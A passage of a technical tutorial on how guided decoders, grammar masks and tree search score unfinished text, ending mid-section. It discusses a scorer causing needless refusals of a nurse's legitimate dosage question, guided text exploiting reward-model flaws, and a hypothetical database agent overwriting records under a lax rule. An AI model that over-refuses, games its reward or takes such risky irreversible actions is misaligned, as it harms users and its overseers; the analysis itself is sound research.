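A forecast of how a text will end can also steer the model as it writes. In guided decoding, a separate scorer changes the odds of each next token. Developers use it to make a model more helpful or less harmful without changing the model's weights. The scorer has to rate texts that have barely begun, so the assumption about how they will continue affects every token.

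At each step, the base model proposes its most likely next tokens, often ten of them. The scorer rates the prefix as it would stand with each token added, and the decoder combines that rating with the base model's own probability:

score(token) = log p(token | prefix) + λ · V(prefix + token)

Here p is the base model's probability, V is the scorer's rating, and λ sets how much the rating counts. (Papers also write λ as β or 1/α.) The decoder either takes the token with the highest score or samples a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. At λ = 0, the rating has no effect.

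Suppose a single token decides between prefixes A and B from the database example, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. A ends at 6 or −6 with equal odds, and B always ends at 4. A scorer that returns own-policy values rates A at 0 and B at 4. At λ = 1, that difference of 4 multiplies the odds of B by e^4, or about 55, so the decoder picks B 98 percent of the time. A scorer that returns best-case values rates A at 6 and B at 4, so the decoder picks A 88 percent of the time.

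### Scores learned from finished texts

The scorer that takes the least work is a reward model that already exists. ARGS, a 2024 method by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, applies an ordinary reward model to each extended prefix. Such a model learns from pairs of complete texts in which people marked the one they preferred. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer text 1 to text 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

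Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model trained only on complete texts can give a prefix any score, because prefix scores don't affect the training loss. In their extreme case, the reward model returns 0 for every prefix and the correct reward for every complete text. It fits the preference data perfectly, but it gives every candidate token the same score until the last one, so the decoder writes exactly what the base model would have written up to that point.

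The theorem shows that training doesn't guarantee useful prefix scores, but in practice the scores are not random, because a neural network computes them with the same weights it uses for complete texts. A rude opening, for example, will probably lower the score of an unfinished reply too. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-2 large as the base model, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57. In translation from English to German, it lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, although the uncertainty on each figure is about 3.5 points. These results suggest that the prefix scores ARGS uses are often useful.

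Rashid and colleagues proposed training on prefixes directly, in a method called PARGS. They cut both texts in each preference pair at many lengths and give every prefix the label of its whole text, so the opening of a preferred answer counts as preferred. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a text in the dataset with one opening is preferred to a text with the other. Scoring prefixes this way assumes that they will continue as they do in the dataset. The score is roughly an own-policy value for whoever wrote the dataset, measured in wins instead of rewards.

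A year later, Rashid and colleagues published a counterexample to their own method. Suppose a dataset contains one excellent answer and two poor ones that all begin with the same words, plus a mediocre answer that begins differently. The mediocre answer loses to the excellent one and beats both poor ones. The shared opening wins only one comparison in three and gets the lower score, even though it is the only way to reach the best answer. With fewer poor answers in the dataset, the ranking could reverse without any change in what people prefer.

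PARGS still did well in the 2024 tests. Its summaries had an average reward of 2.36, compared with 2.2 for the best of ten complete summaries and 2.41 for PPO, a reinforcement learning method that retrains the base model. In dialogue with Llama-2-7B, however, it reached only −0.88, while the best of ten answers reached 0.17. Because the reward model PARGS used there was about twenty times smaller than the language model, scoring ten tokens at every step added 47 percent to the computation, while writing ten answers adds 900 percent.

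### Letting a model continue the text

Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, assumes that the base model will write the rest of the answer. One version samples complete answers from the base model and trains a scorer to predict each answer's final reward from every prefix. Because many answers share similar prefixes, the scorer learns their average reward, which is the base model's V_own. Another version, CD-Q, trains the score of each prefix toward the average score of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Both versions estimate the same value, but CD-Q can learn from texts that the base model did not write.

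The decoder can use the scorer to choose single tokens or whole blocks. To choose a block, the base model generates K alternatives of M tokens each, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest score. When the reward was the length of the reply, choosing among 6 blocks at a time did about as well as choosing among 50 complete replies. When the reward was for helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing single tokens brought little improvement. Choosing blocks brought much more, but less than choosing among complete replies.

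Longer blocks, up to the 32 tokens tested, generally gave better results. A likely reason is that they leave less of the answer to forecast. If the block is the whole answer, no forecast is needed and the method becomes best-of-K. But the scorers were also worse than the reward model they had learned from at judging complete answers, which require no forecast. When Mudgal and colleagues tested both on pairs of complete answers, the scorers agreed with people on 63 percent of the pairs and the reward model on 71 percent.

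Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q\**, argued against using the base model to finish the text, because guidance is supposed to produce something better than the base model would. They instead used an aligned model, which has already been fine-tuned toward human preferences. In their tests, this fine-tuning was done with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The aligned model writes a complete continuation for each of ten candidate tokens, and a reward model scores each finished text.

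A penalty weight controls how far fine-tuning moves the aligned model, and the rating depends on that distance. With a weight of 5, a perfectly fine-tuned model would end prefix A at 6 about 92 percent of the time, and its average would be 5.0, so A would beat B. With a weight of 10, the average would be only 3.2, and B would stay ahead. As the weight approaches zero, the model comes to always pick the best ending, and its own-policy value approaches V_best. The theory in *Transfer Q\** is consistent with this, since its bound on the distance from the highest possible reward shrinks as the penalty weight does.

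If the available model was aligned to a different reward, the method gives more weight to continuations that score higher under the target reward than under the original one. This reweighted version beat the other decoding methods in tests with artificial and real differences between rewards. Using the continuations without reweighting worked poorly in the artificial tests.

GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts in each of three setups where the two rewards matched. *Transfer Q\** won or tied against controlled decoding in 65 to 67 percent of cases, and against the DPO model writing alone in 70 to 77 percent. These figures count ties as successes, so two equally good methods would both score above 50 percent. The comparison with controlled decoding is also hard to interpret because Chakraborty and colleagues had no access to the original code and used an approximate version without a trained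 scorer. *Transfer Q\** also draws its candidate tokens from the aligned model, so part of its advantage may come from better candidates rather than from its forecasts.

The method also takes a lot of compute. If the decoder runs ten full continuations at every token, as the published algorithm specifies, a 500-token answer requires generating about 1.25 million tokens of continuations, which are then discarded.

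### Training on the best next token

FaRMA, the method that Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2025, assumes the best continuation. Its scorer should obey the rule for best-case values described earlier:

V(prefix) = max over next tokens of V(prefix + token)

Training alternates between two tasks. In one, the scorer learns from preferences between complete texts. In the other, it uses prefixes of preferred texts to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the rule. Computing the maximum would normally take one call to the scorer for each token in the vocabulary, so FaRMA's scorer rates all next tokens in a single call.

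Rashid and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, no prefix scores higher than a prefix of the best text. They also prove that controlled decoding does not guarantee this, using the rewards 6, 4 and −6 from the example of A and B. In that example, controlled decoding prefers B although only A can lead to the best text.

The experiments compared the methods on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and on dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A reward model trained on complete texts, separate from FaRMA's scorer, rated the results.

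| Method | Assumed continuation | Reward, 100 summaries | Reward, 50 dialogues | Minutes for the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | – | 0.98 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | none defined | 1.46 | 1.41 | 32 |
| PARGS | as in the dataset | 1.56 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled decoding | base model | 1.15 | 1.24 | 29 |
| FaRMA | best available | 2.05 | 1.80 | 5 |

On summaries, FaRMA matched PPO at 2.05 and nearly matched DPO at 2.08. The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.19, so its lead on summaries is probably real, but its lead over PARGS in dialogue could easily be chance. The large saving in time comes from rating all tokens in one call, which doesn't depend on assuming the best continuation.

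The table is weaker evidence against V_own than it seems. Controlled decoding chose one token at a time in this comparison, but it had worked much better choosing blocks of tokens in Mudgal and colleagues' dialogue tests. Average rewards also don't measure how far each method moved from the base model, so some methods may have scored higher only because they moved further.

### Which value is exact for which goal

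Each of these scorers can be right for some purpose. To find out which, suppose the goal is to sample from the base model's texts after giving each text a weight φ, so that texts with a higher weight become more common. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, derive the exact way to do this one token at a time:

new probability of a token ∝ p(token | prefix) × E[φ | prefix + token]

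The expectation is over the base model's continuations. The formula comes from summing the weighted probabilities of all complete texts that begin with the extended prefix. This sum equals the prefix's probability times the average weight of its endings. The three goals below differ only in φ.

| Goal | Weight φ of a complete text | Exact value of a prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sample base-model texts that have a certain property | 1 with the property, 0 without | V_own, the base model's chance of producing the property |
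| Maximize reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the base model | exp(λ × reward) | V_λ, the exponential formula |
| Maximize reward alone | the limit as λ grows | V_best |

To sample replies with a given property exactly, a decoder multiplies the base model's probability for each token by that token's value. Suppose the property is politeness, two tokens are equally likely, and the base model ends politely 20 percent of the time after the first and 80 percent of the time after the second. The exact sampler chooses them with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If the decoder instead put these values in the exponent with λ = 1, the probabilities would be 0.35 and 0.65, and it would choose the worse token too often. A grammar mask, which blocks tokens that would break a required format, is a rough version of the exact sampler that checks only whether a token's chance of success is zero.

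For the goal with a penalty, the exact score is log p + λV_λ, which is the decoding formula from the start of the section with the exponential value in place of V. *Transfer Q\**, FaRMA and controlled decoding use other values in that formula. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the controlled decoding rule is optimal, but for a narrower objective. It gives the best trade-off between reward and divergence for a single token if the base model writes everything after it, whereas a real guided decoder also steers the later tokens.

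For A and B, these are the probabilities of choosing A, in percent:

| λ | Exact, using V_λ | Using V_own | Using V_best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.3 | 48 | 23 | 65 |
| 1 | 79 | 2 | 88 |
| 3 | 99.5 | under 0.001 | 99.8 |

V_own is closer to the exact answer when guidance is weak, because the base model will write most of the text as it would without guidance, while V_best is closer when guidance is strong. A developer who raises λ but keeps a V_own scorer therefore makes the scorer's assumption less accurate.

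Exact values are not available for real language models, and small errors add up. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, where the goal is to sample texts without any c. A correct sampler would choose a and b equally often. If the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10 percent, the sampler chooses a 52.4 percent of the time. This hardly matters for one token, but over 10,000 tokens it produces about 240 extra a's, nearly five times the normal random variation. In a second example, the scorer's values are correct but arrive one token late, so all the candidates for the next token get the same rating and the scorer has no influence on the choice.

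Twisted sequential Monte Carlo reduces the damage from such errors. It extends many prefixes in parallel and regularly compares each one's score with its score a step earlier. It copies prefixes whose scores have risen and tends to drop those whose scores have fallen. At the end, it replaces the forecast with the true weight φ of each finished text. A poor scorer wastes samples on the wrong prefixes, but with enough prefixes the results still approach the intended distribution. An ordinary guided decoder makes no such correction after choosing a token.

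Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the most aggressive search does not always find the highest reward. They construct a case in which the scorer returns the exact value for sampling. With that scorer, a method designed for sampling earns more reward than one designed for maximization.

### Whether the value should depend on the base model

Rashid and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to guide with a value that depends on the base model, because guidance is meant to improve on that model. This is correct if the only goal is the highest reward and the decoder can choose any token. The tokens the base model tends to choose are then irrelevant, and V_best is the exact value.

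But FaRMA's own decoding rule includes log p, so it isn't aimed at that goal. It balances reward against staying close to the base model, and the exact value for this balance is V_λ, an average over the base model's continuations. In the example with equal odds, V_best does almost as well as the exact value. At λ = 1, the reward minus the penalty is 4.85 with the exact value, 4.82 with V_best and 3.42 with V_own. The counterexample does show a weakness in controlled decoding.

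The result reverses if the base model ends A at 6 only once in a million times and at −6 otherwise. V_best for A is still 6, so at λ = 1 the decoder still picks A 88 percent of the time. At the next token, the scorer multiplies the odds of the good ending by e^12, or about 163,000, but those odds start at about one in a million, so the decoder reaches 6 in only 14 percent of its attempts from A. Its average reward over both prefixes is −3.3, worse than the −1 the base model would get without guidance. A decoder with V_own almost always picks B and gets 4.

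Many methods make a rare ending even harder to reach because they consider only the base model's top candidates. *Transfer Q\** does this, and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses the same shortcut to avoid scoring the whole vocabulary. If the decoder considers only the top ten tokens and the token that leads to 6 is not among them, the decoder can never choose it. The relevant best case is then the best ending it can reach using only top-ten tokens at every step, which again depends on the base model.

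FaRMA trains its scorer to predict V_best, but if any string of tokens counts as a continuation, V_best hardly differs between good and bad prefixes. A perfect scorer would therefore provide almost no guidance, much like the reward model that returns 0 for every prefix. FaRMA's good results probably depend on its scorer not matching V_best exactly, since it learns from a limited set of ordinary texts. Imperfect training also biases the scores upward, because the largest of many inexact estimates is likely to be too high, and the training rule passes that overestimate back to earlier prefixes.

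Even so, a scorer doesn't need to exactly match the model it guides. Mudgal and colleagues trained scorers with the smallest PaLM 2 model and used them to guide two larger ones, with results about as good as best-of-K. A scorer's predictions have to reflect what the guided model can plausibly write, and related models are often similar enough in what they can write.

### Why an underestimate still improves the text

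V_own for the base model assumes that guidance stops after the next token. If guidance continues and works, the final reward will be higher on average than V_own predicted. In the original example, the base model's value before the choice between A and B is 2, the average of 0 and 4. Guidance with V_own at λ = 1 raises this forecast to 3.93 by mostly choosing B. When it occasionally chooses A, it then steers almost every text to 6 instead of −6, which raises the average reward to 4.04.

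This works because V_own stays the same on average when the base model chooses the next token. Any decoder that shifts probability toward tokens with higher V_own raises that average, and each later step can raise it further. V_own equals the actual reward at the end of the text, so these gains add up to a higher average reward than the base model's, as long as the scorer's values are accurate. Choosing tokens by V_best doesn't guarantee an improvement, as the million-to-one case showed.

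*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) applies this idea to a recommender system that builds its suggestions from a finite set of codes. The paper describes guidance as one step of policy improvement, the reinforcement learning operation that uses a policy's current values to make it better. Because each step compares a limited number of codes, the decoder can compute the improved probabilities directly, without training a new model.

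One step of improvement does not give the best possible result, however. In the original example, the decoder earns 4.04 with V_own, but would earn 5.57 with the exact value. V_own can put prefixes in the wrong order because it underestimates some more than others. The underestimate is largest for prefixes like A, where careful steering would make the most difference.

### Updating the forecast as the guidance improves

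One remedy is to measure the value again with guidance switched on. At λ = 1, the guided decoder ends A at 6 almost every time. A new scorer trained on those texts would rate A at nearly 6 and B at 4, and the decoder would start choosing A. In the million-to-one case, the same procedure would rate A at about −4.3, because the guided decoder still usually fails there, and the decoder would still choose B. The new scorer's ratings therefore reflect what guidance can actually achieve. They aren't quite exact for the goal with a penalty, because they include the reward from later steering but not its divergence from the base model.

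Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, developed this remedy as iterative value refinement. They sample four answers per prompt from the base model and train a scorer on the final rewards. They then use the scorer to guide the next set of answers and train it again on those. The language model's weights never change. In the tests below, the decoder generated text in blocks and kept several candidate texts at a time.

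| Scorer | Summaries, average reward | Dialogue, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.2 | – |
| Reward model applied to prefixes (ARGS) | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| Base-model forecast (FUDGE) | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Four answers per prompt, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Four answers per prompt, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Here a forecast based on the base model clearly beat an ordinary reward model, the opposite of the ranking in the FaRMA tests. It also achieved most of the total improvement on summaries. A second round added only 0.05 on summaries but 0.3 in dialogue, where a third round raised the reward only slightly, to 3.15. GPT-4 rated the refined method's dialogue answers above the base model's in 77.5 percent of comparisons, against 64.9 percent for FUDGE and 72.5 percent for DPO. Liu and colleagues estimate that training took half as much computation as DPO but eight times as much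 as FUDGE.

Refinement can correct predictions only for prefixes that the guided model still generates. After one round at λ = 1, the decoder chooses A in about 2 percent of texts, which is enough to discover that A now ends well. At λ = 3, it chooses A about six times in a million, so a new set of training texts will almost certainly contain no example of it. Strong guidance in the first round can therefore prevent later rounds from correcting its mistakes. Sampling several answers per prompt helps, and so would collecting some texts with weaker guidance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that the method can't find good answers far outside what the base model normally writes.

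The refined scorer helped models of other sizes about as much as the model it learned from. Liu and colleagues trained it on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used it to guide models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on an instruction-following task. The average reward rose by 11.5, 11.8 and 12.8 points, respectively.

### When the reward measures safety

If the reward measures safety, an underestimate makes the decoder too cautious. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. When an answer opens with the number, the base model continues with treatment advice 70 percent of the time and with something harmful 30 percent of the time. A refusal is always safe. On a scale from 0 to 1, V_own therefore gives the useful opening 0.7 and the refusal 1. At λ = 10, this gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 20. Yet if the decoder chose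 the useful opening and kept steering, it would almost always avoid the harmful ending, so 0.7 is too low and most of the added refusals are unnecessary.

V_best has the reverse problem. Both openings can end safely, so both score 1, which is reasonable here. But an opening that starts to explain how to poison someone may also score close to 1 if the reward model gives a high score to a harmful passage followed by a retraction. The score then does little to steer the decoder away from that opening, and a user who watches the answer appear word by word will read the harmful part before the retraction.

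A developer also cannot rely on V_own's caution, which depends on guidance continuing and working as intended. If guided text scores well only because it exploits a flaw in the reward model, the result can be less safe than V_own predicted. V_own is also an average, so a 1 percent chance of a terrible answer lowers it by only 0.01 on this scale, which a small gain in helpfulness can outweigh.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tries to prevent this last trade with SITAlign, a method that maximizes helpfulness while keeping the predicted harmlessness of the ending above a threshold. The paper sets the threshold from data. Harmlessness scores are on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless. In one test, SITAlign met the threshold and beat an earlier method for combining several rewards by 22.3 percent in GPT-4's judgments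 of helpfulness.

The requirement applies only to the average over the next tokens and their continuations. If half the likely endings score −2 and the other half −22, the average is exactly −12 and the decoder may proceed, even though half the endings are far below the threshold. The forecast is also likely to be too optimistic. SITAlign estimates harmlessness as *Transfer Q\** would, by letting a baseline model for that reward finish the text, but the actual decoder also steers toward helpfulness. Unlike the base model's V_own, this forecast may therefore assume a safer continuation than the user will get.

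Liu and colleagues tested how the choice of completer affects safety. They trained one scorer on answers from a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and another on answers from an uncensored version of that model. They used each scorer to guide both models on 200 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

| Model that writes the answers | No guidance | Scorer from the safety-trained model | Scorer from the uncensored model |
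|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 92.9% safe | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Uncensored | 65.3% safe | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The scorer from the uncensored model did better in both cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that this model's answers were more varied and so provided better training data. Another possible explanation is that a safety-trained model often recovers from a dangerous opening by refusing later, which makes it hard to tell from its endings which openings are dangerous. An uncensored model follows the same opening to a harmful end, so the scorer can more easily learn the difference. The advantage is only about three prompts for the safety-trained model and ten for the uncensored one, so it could be partly chance.

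Even with guidance from the better scorer, the uncensored model still gave unsafe answers about one time in seven. Mudgal and colleagues, who also tested harmlessness, reported that alignment methods improved safety inconsistently and urged extreme caution in using them for this purpose.

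## Decoding under hard constraints that a prefix can still meet

A learned scorer makes bad endings less likely but doesn't rule them out, and some users need a guarantee. A program that reads a model's output as JSON, a standard text format for data, may crash if one bracket is missing. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents this with a grammar, a set of rules that defines the valid texts, and a parser, a program that checks the text against those rules as the model generates it.

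The decoder repeats four steps for every token:

1. The base model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The parser finds every token after which no valid text is possible.
3. The decoder sets the probabilities of those tokens to zero. This step is called masking.
4. The decoder divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and samples a token.

The mask allows the end-of-text marker only when the text is already valid, so any text that ends with it is valid. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's API and the open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar among the systems that work this way.

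Using a mask means assuming the best continuation of each prefix. If the reward is 1 for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one, the mask keeps exactly the prefixes whose V_best is 1. These are the prefixes with at least one valid ending, however unlikely the base model is to write it.

### Valid texts with the wrong probabilities

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with texts of five binary digits. A text that starts with 1 can continue in any way, but a text that starts with 0 has to be 00000. So 17 of the 32 possible texts are valid. The base model picks every digit with even odds, so it writes each of the 32 equally often. If a user sampled from it and threw away the invalid texts, each valid text would make up 1/17 of those left, or about 6 percent.

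With a mask, the first digit can be 0 or 1, and the decoder picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask removes the 1 at every step, so the text always ends as 00000. That text therefore appears 50 percent of the time, 8.5 times as often as it should, while each of the other 16 appears about 3 percent of the time. The error happens at the first digit because the mask allows both digits, although the base model would go on to write a valid text only once in 16 tries after a 0 and every time after a 1.

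A decoder that always takes the most likely allowed token has a similar problem. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the base model's most likely next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar forbids both. The decoder picks "real", which leads to "real disaster", although "major success" would have been valid and correct.

### The correction from Bayes' rule

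Let h(prefix) be the probability that the base model, continuing without a mask, ends with a valid text. This is its V_own for validity. Park and colleagues introduced the quantity to this field in 2024 as "expected future grammaticality", and later papers also call it future validity or survival probability. The correct probability of a token is its probability given that the finished text will be valid:

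P(token | prefix, valid) = P(token and valid | prefix) / P(valid | prefix)

P(token and valid | prefix) = p(token | prefix) × P(valid | prefix + token)

P(token | prefix, valid) = p(token | prefix) × h(prefix + token) / h(prefix)

The first two lines are Bayes' rule, and the third combines them using the definition of h. In the example, h is 17/32 before the first digit, 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is ½ × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17, as it should be.

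The same rule came up in guided decoding as the exact way to sample texts with a given property. Masking replaces h with 1 for every allowed token. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that this is exact only if h is the same for all the allowed tokens, since only the ratios between the values of h matter. In their example, the base model starts with a 60 percent of the time and with b 40 percent of the time. It would then finish validly in 10 percent of cases after a and 1 percent after b. A mask still picks b 40 percent of the time, although the correct figure is about 6 percent.

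Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the error as total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, the masked output of Qwen3-8B was between 0.17 and 0.68 away from the correct distribution. In another test, each text had 30 binary digits, at most 15 of them ones, and the base model picked 1 with probability 0.7. The mask does nothing until the text has used up its 15 ones, and then it forces zeros to the end. A corrected decoder lowers the probability of a 1 from the start, to 0.48 for the first digit. In this test, the masked output was 0.91 away from the correct distribution.

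Their most extreme result is a distance of 0.99995, for Qwen3-8B on strings of balanced brackets. In that test, the model had only about one chance in 70 million of writing a valid string, and nearly all of that chance came from the empty string. The "correct" output is therefore almost always empty, which few users would want. Correcting for h restores the base model's preferences among valid texts, so it is useful only if those preferences are sensible.

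For ordinary tasks they often are. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model translate 1,034 questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The queries returned the right result 52.5 percent of the time with a mask and 57.8 percent of the time with exact sampling from the correct distribution.

### Estimating h

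Computing h exactly is rarely possible. Nie and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets. No efficient algorithm is known for #P-hard counting problems. If the base model gives every symbol equal probability, h is the share of endings that are valid, so a fast way to compute h would also be a fast way to count valid texts. A simpler grammar doesn't remove the difficulty, because h also depends on the base model, and Parys and colleagues note that language models don't provide the total probability of a set of future texts.

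Rollouts give the most direct estimate. Nie and colleagues compared several estimates on bracket strings of up to 16 symbols, using a toy language model small enough that they could compute the exact answer.

| Estimate of h | Distance from the correct distribution | Extra model evaluations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every allowed token (mask) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One step ahead, reusing the current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
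| One step ahead, with new probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| 4 rollouts per candidate token | 0.047 | 43 |
| 8 rollouts per candidate token | 0.018 | 86 |
| Exact, computed in advance | 0.014 | 0 |

The remaining 0.014 is sampling noise. Eight rollouts remove nearly all of the distortion, but they require 86 extra evaluations per token, which is too many for most applications. The one-step estimates add up the probabilities of the tokens that the grammar allows next. The version that needs no extra evaluations is too crude to rely on, since it increased the distortion for three of four JSON formats.

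Rejection sampling avoids estimating h. It lets the base model write freely and discards invalid texts, which takes 1/h attempts on average, with h measured at the start. That is about two attempts in the 17-string example and 70 million for Qwen3-8B's brackets. Parys and colleagues reduce the number of attempts by recording every dead end the parser finds. If the first attempt begins with 01, which no valid text does, the sampler never generates that prefix again, and the chance that the next attempt is valid rises from 53 to 71 percent. The sampler picks tokens with the same ratio formula, using an upper limit on h that falls as it finds more dead ends. Because it still discards any invalid text, its output is exact from the first sample.

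On the SQL questions, this took 1.11 attempts per query, compared with 2.06 for plain rejection sampling. It works less well when valid texts are rare or when the dead ends have little in common. In one test that required long database scripts, no exact method got 100 valid samples from the Qwen models in 2,000 attempts. ASAp, an older method by Park and colleagues, also records dead ends but keeps the mask on while sampling, so its early output is still distorted. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

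Özgü and colleagues instead learn h once for each grammar. Their method, SHIM, has the base model write 1,000 texts without a mask and labels every prefix with whether its text turned out valid. A small model then predicts that label from the parser's current state, the partly written word and the candidate token. These inputs are already available during masking, so the prediction adds little work.

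On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, SHIM's output was four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masked output, measured by average KL divergence. The simplest version with all the inputs took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On SQL, SHIM improved results on three of the four queries tested but worsened them on the fourth, which joined two tables. The parser's state may not contain enough information about such a choice. The researchers measured divergence only on valid texts that the base model had written in 1,000 attempts, so the results are weak evidence about grammars that the model almost never satisfies.

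Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model to imitate the base model. It is a much simpler statistical model, and a computer can add up its future probabilities exactly. They combine its estimate of h with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many prefixes in parallel and copies the promising ones. With 16 prefixes, accuracy at writing function calls rose from 69.7 to 71.6 percent. Generation took 3 to 10 times as long as without constraints, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. An ordinary mask adds 8 percent to generation time.

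Tuccio and colleagues change the model instead of h. They train it on its own masked outputs, rewarding texts that are likely under the original model and from which that model could reconstruct the input. Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, this improved scores by an average of 9.8 points over taking the most likely allowed token, without adding computation when the model runs. However, each new grammar requires new training, and the trained model's output no longer follows the original model's probabilities.

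### Masks combined with speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once, accepting or replacing each one so that the output has exactly the large model's probabilities. Many systems combine this with a mask to save time. Nie and colleagues prove that the combination does not sample correctly from the valid texts, even though speculative decoding is exact for whatever probabilities it receives.

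Let q be the small model's masked and rescaled probabilities and p̃ the large model's. The system accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p̃/q). If it rejects the draft, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p̃ is larger than q, in proportion to the difference. A given token can therefore enter the text in two ways:

- as an accepted draft, with probability min(p̃, q)
- as a replacement, with probability p̃ − q if this is positive and 0 otherwise

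These always add up to p̃, the large model's masked probability, so the finished texts have the same distortion as under an ordinary mask. In the 17-string example, the faster system would still write 00000 half the time. In 33 combinations of models and grammars, the measured output was within 0.007 of this prediction.

The remedy is to multiply the large model's probabilities by h before the check. Nie and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B on six JSON formats, estimating h one step ahead for the four most likely tokens. Speed fell from 87 to 61 tokens per second. A version that reused existing probabilities ran at 85, but it used the same crude estimate that had worsened results on other JSON formats. They didn't measure whether either version brought complete texts closer to the correct distribution.

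### A safe ending has to be enforced

A mask can guarantee a valid text only because it stays in place until the end. In the 17-string example, the prefix 0 passes the check because it has one valid completion, 00000. If the decoder turned off the mask after that first digit, the prefix would still have passed, but the base model would go on to write an invalid text 15 times in 16.

Safety rules for agents can fail in this way. Suppose a company lets its database agent run any command as long as someone could still restore the customer records afterward. The agent overwrites the old database, which the rule permits because there is a backup. The new copy turns out to be corrupted, and in this situation the agent restores the backup only 2 percent of the time. Unless someone steps in, the company therefore has a 2 percent chance of recovering its records. The rule would stop the agent from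 deleting the last backup, but it doesn't require anyone to restore the records by a deadline.

This problem also occurs on a small scale in text generation, where an ordinary mask lets a model keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens, because each bracket could still be closed later. With a limit of 128 tokens, only about 95 percent of the masked JSON outputs in Dang and colleagues' tests were valid. Their solution works backward from the last token to find which parser states can still reach a valid ending in the remaining tokens, and it blocks every token that leads to any other state. All the outputs were then valid, and generation took 10 percent longer than without constraints, compared with 8 percent longer for the ordinary mask.

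A similar rule for the database agent would block any command that leaves too little time for a restore, and would start the restore at the last moment it could still finish in time. This requires a fallback policy that can take over from the agent. Safety is also harder to guarantee here than valid JSON. A decoder controls every token, but a server can crash during a restore, so a path to safety that depends on the server staying up is only a best case.

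The guarantee also covers only what the parser checks. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that a mask doesn't ensure that a generated program is semantically correct. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) built a parser that tracks variables and their types as well as checking format, and used it to generate video game scripts that run without errors. To guarantee this, they had to restrict the programming language and carefully design the commands the scripts could use. Which table a database command should delete depends on what the company wants, and a grammar can enforce that only if someone has written it into the rules.

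## Comparing unfinished plans in tree search

Most of the decoders described so far extend a single text and never revise a token. Tree search keeps several unfinished plans, compares them and uses its computation on the ones that look best. Game programs have relied on it for decades, and developers now use it to improve language models' performance in mathematics and programming. The search needs a forecast for each plan and a rule for combining forecasts from different parts of the tree.

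### Beam search

The three Saturday mornings from the database example form a small tree. Suppose a planner can try out the whole job on a practice copy, and the agent's own choices determine every ending. The agent can reach 6 or −6 after A, only 4 after B, and 5 or −1 after C.

Beam search goes through the tree level by level. At each level, it extends each plan it holds by one step in several ways, scores the results, and keeps only the best few, up to a set number called the beam width. With a width of 2 and own-policy values as scores, the search keeps C at 4.4 and B at 4, and deletes A at 0. One level later, it compares the endings under C and B and returns the 5. It never reaches the 6 under A. With best-case values, it would have kept A and C and found the 6.

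V_own ranks A last because it assumes that the agent will choose A's ending by a coin flip. That assumption is wrong here because the search chooses the ending. It would be right if the planner used the search only to pick a first step and then let the agent finish alone. Hariri and colleagues show that if a search commits to one prefix and returns one sampled ending, the best score is the expected reward under the policy that will finish the plan.

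### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search can't recover a plan it has deleted. Monte Carlo tree search keeps every plan in the tree and decides how often to revisit each one. In its classic version, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), each round has four stages:

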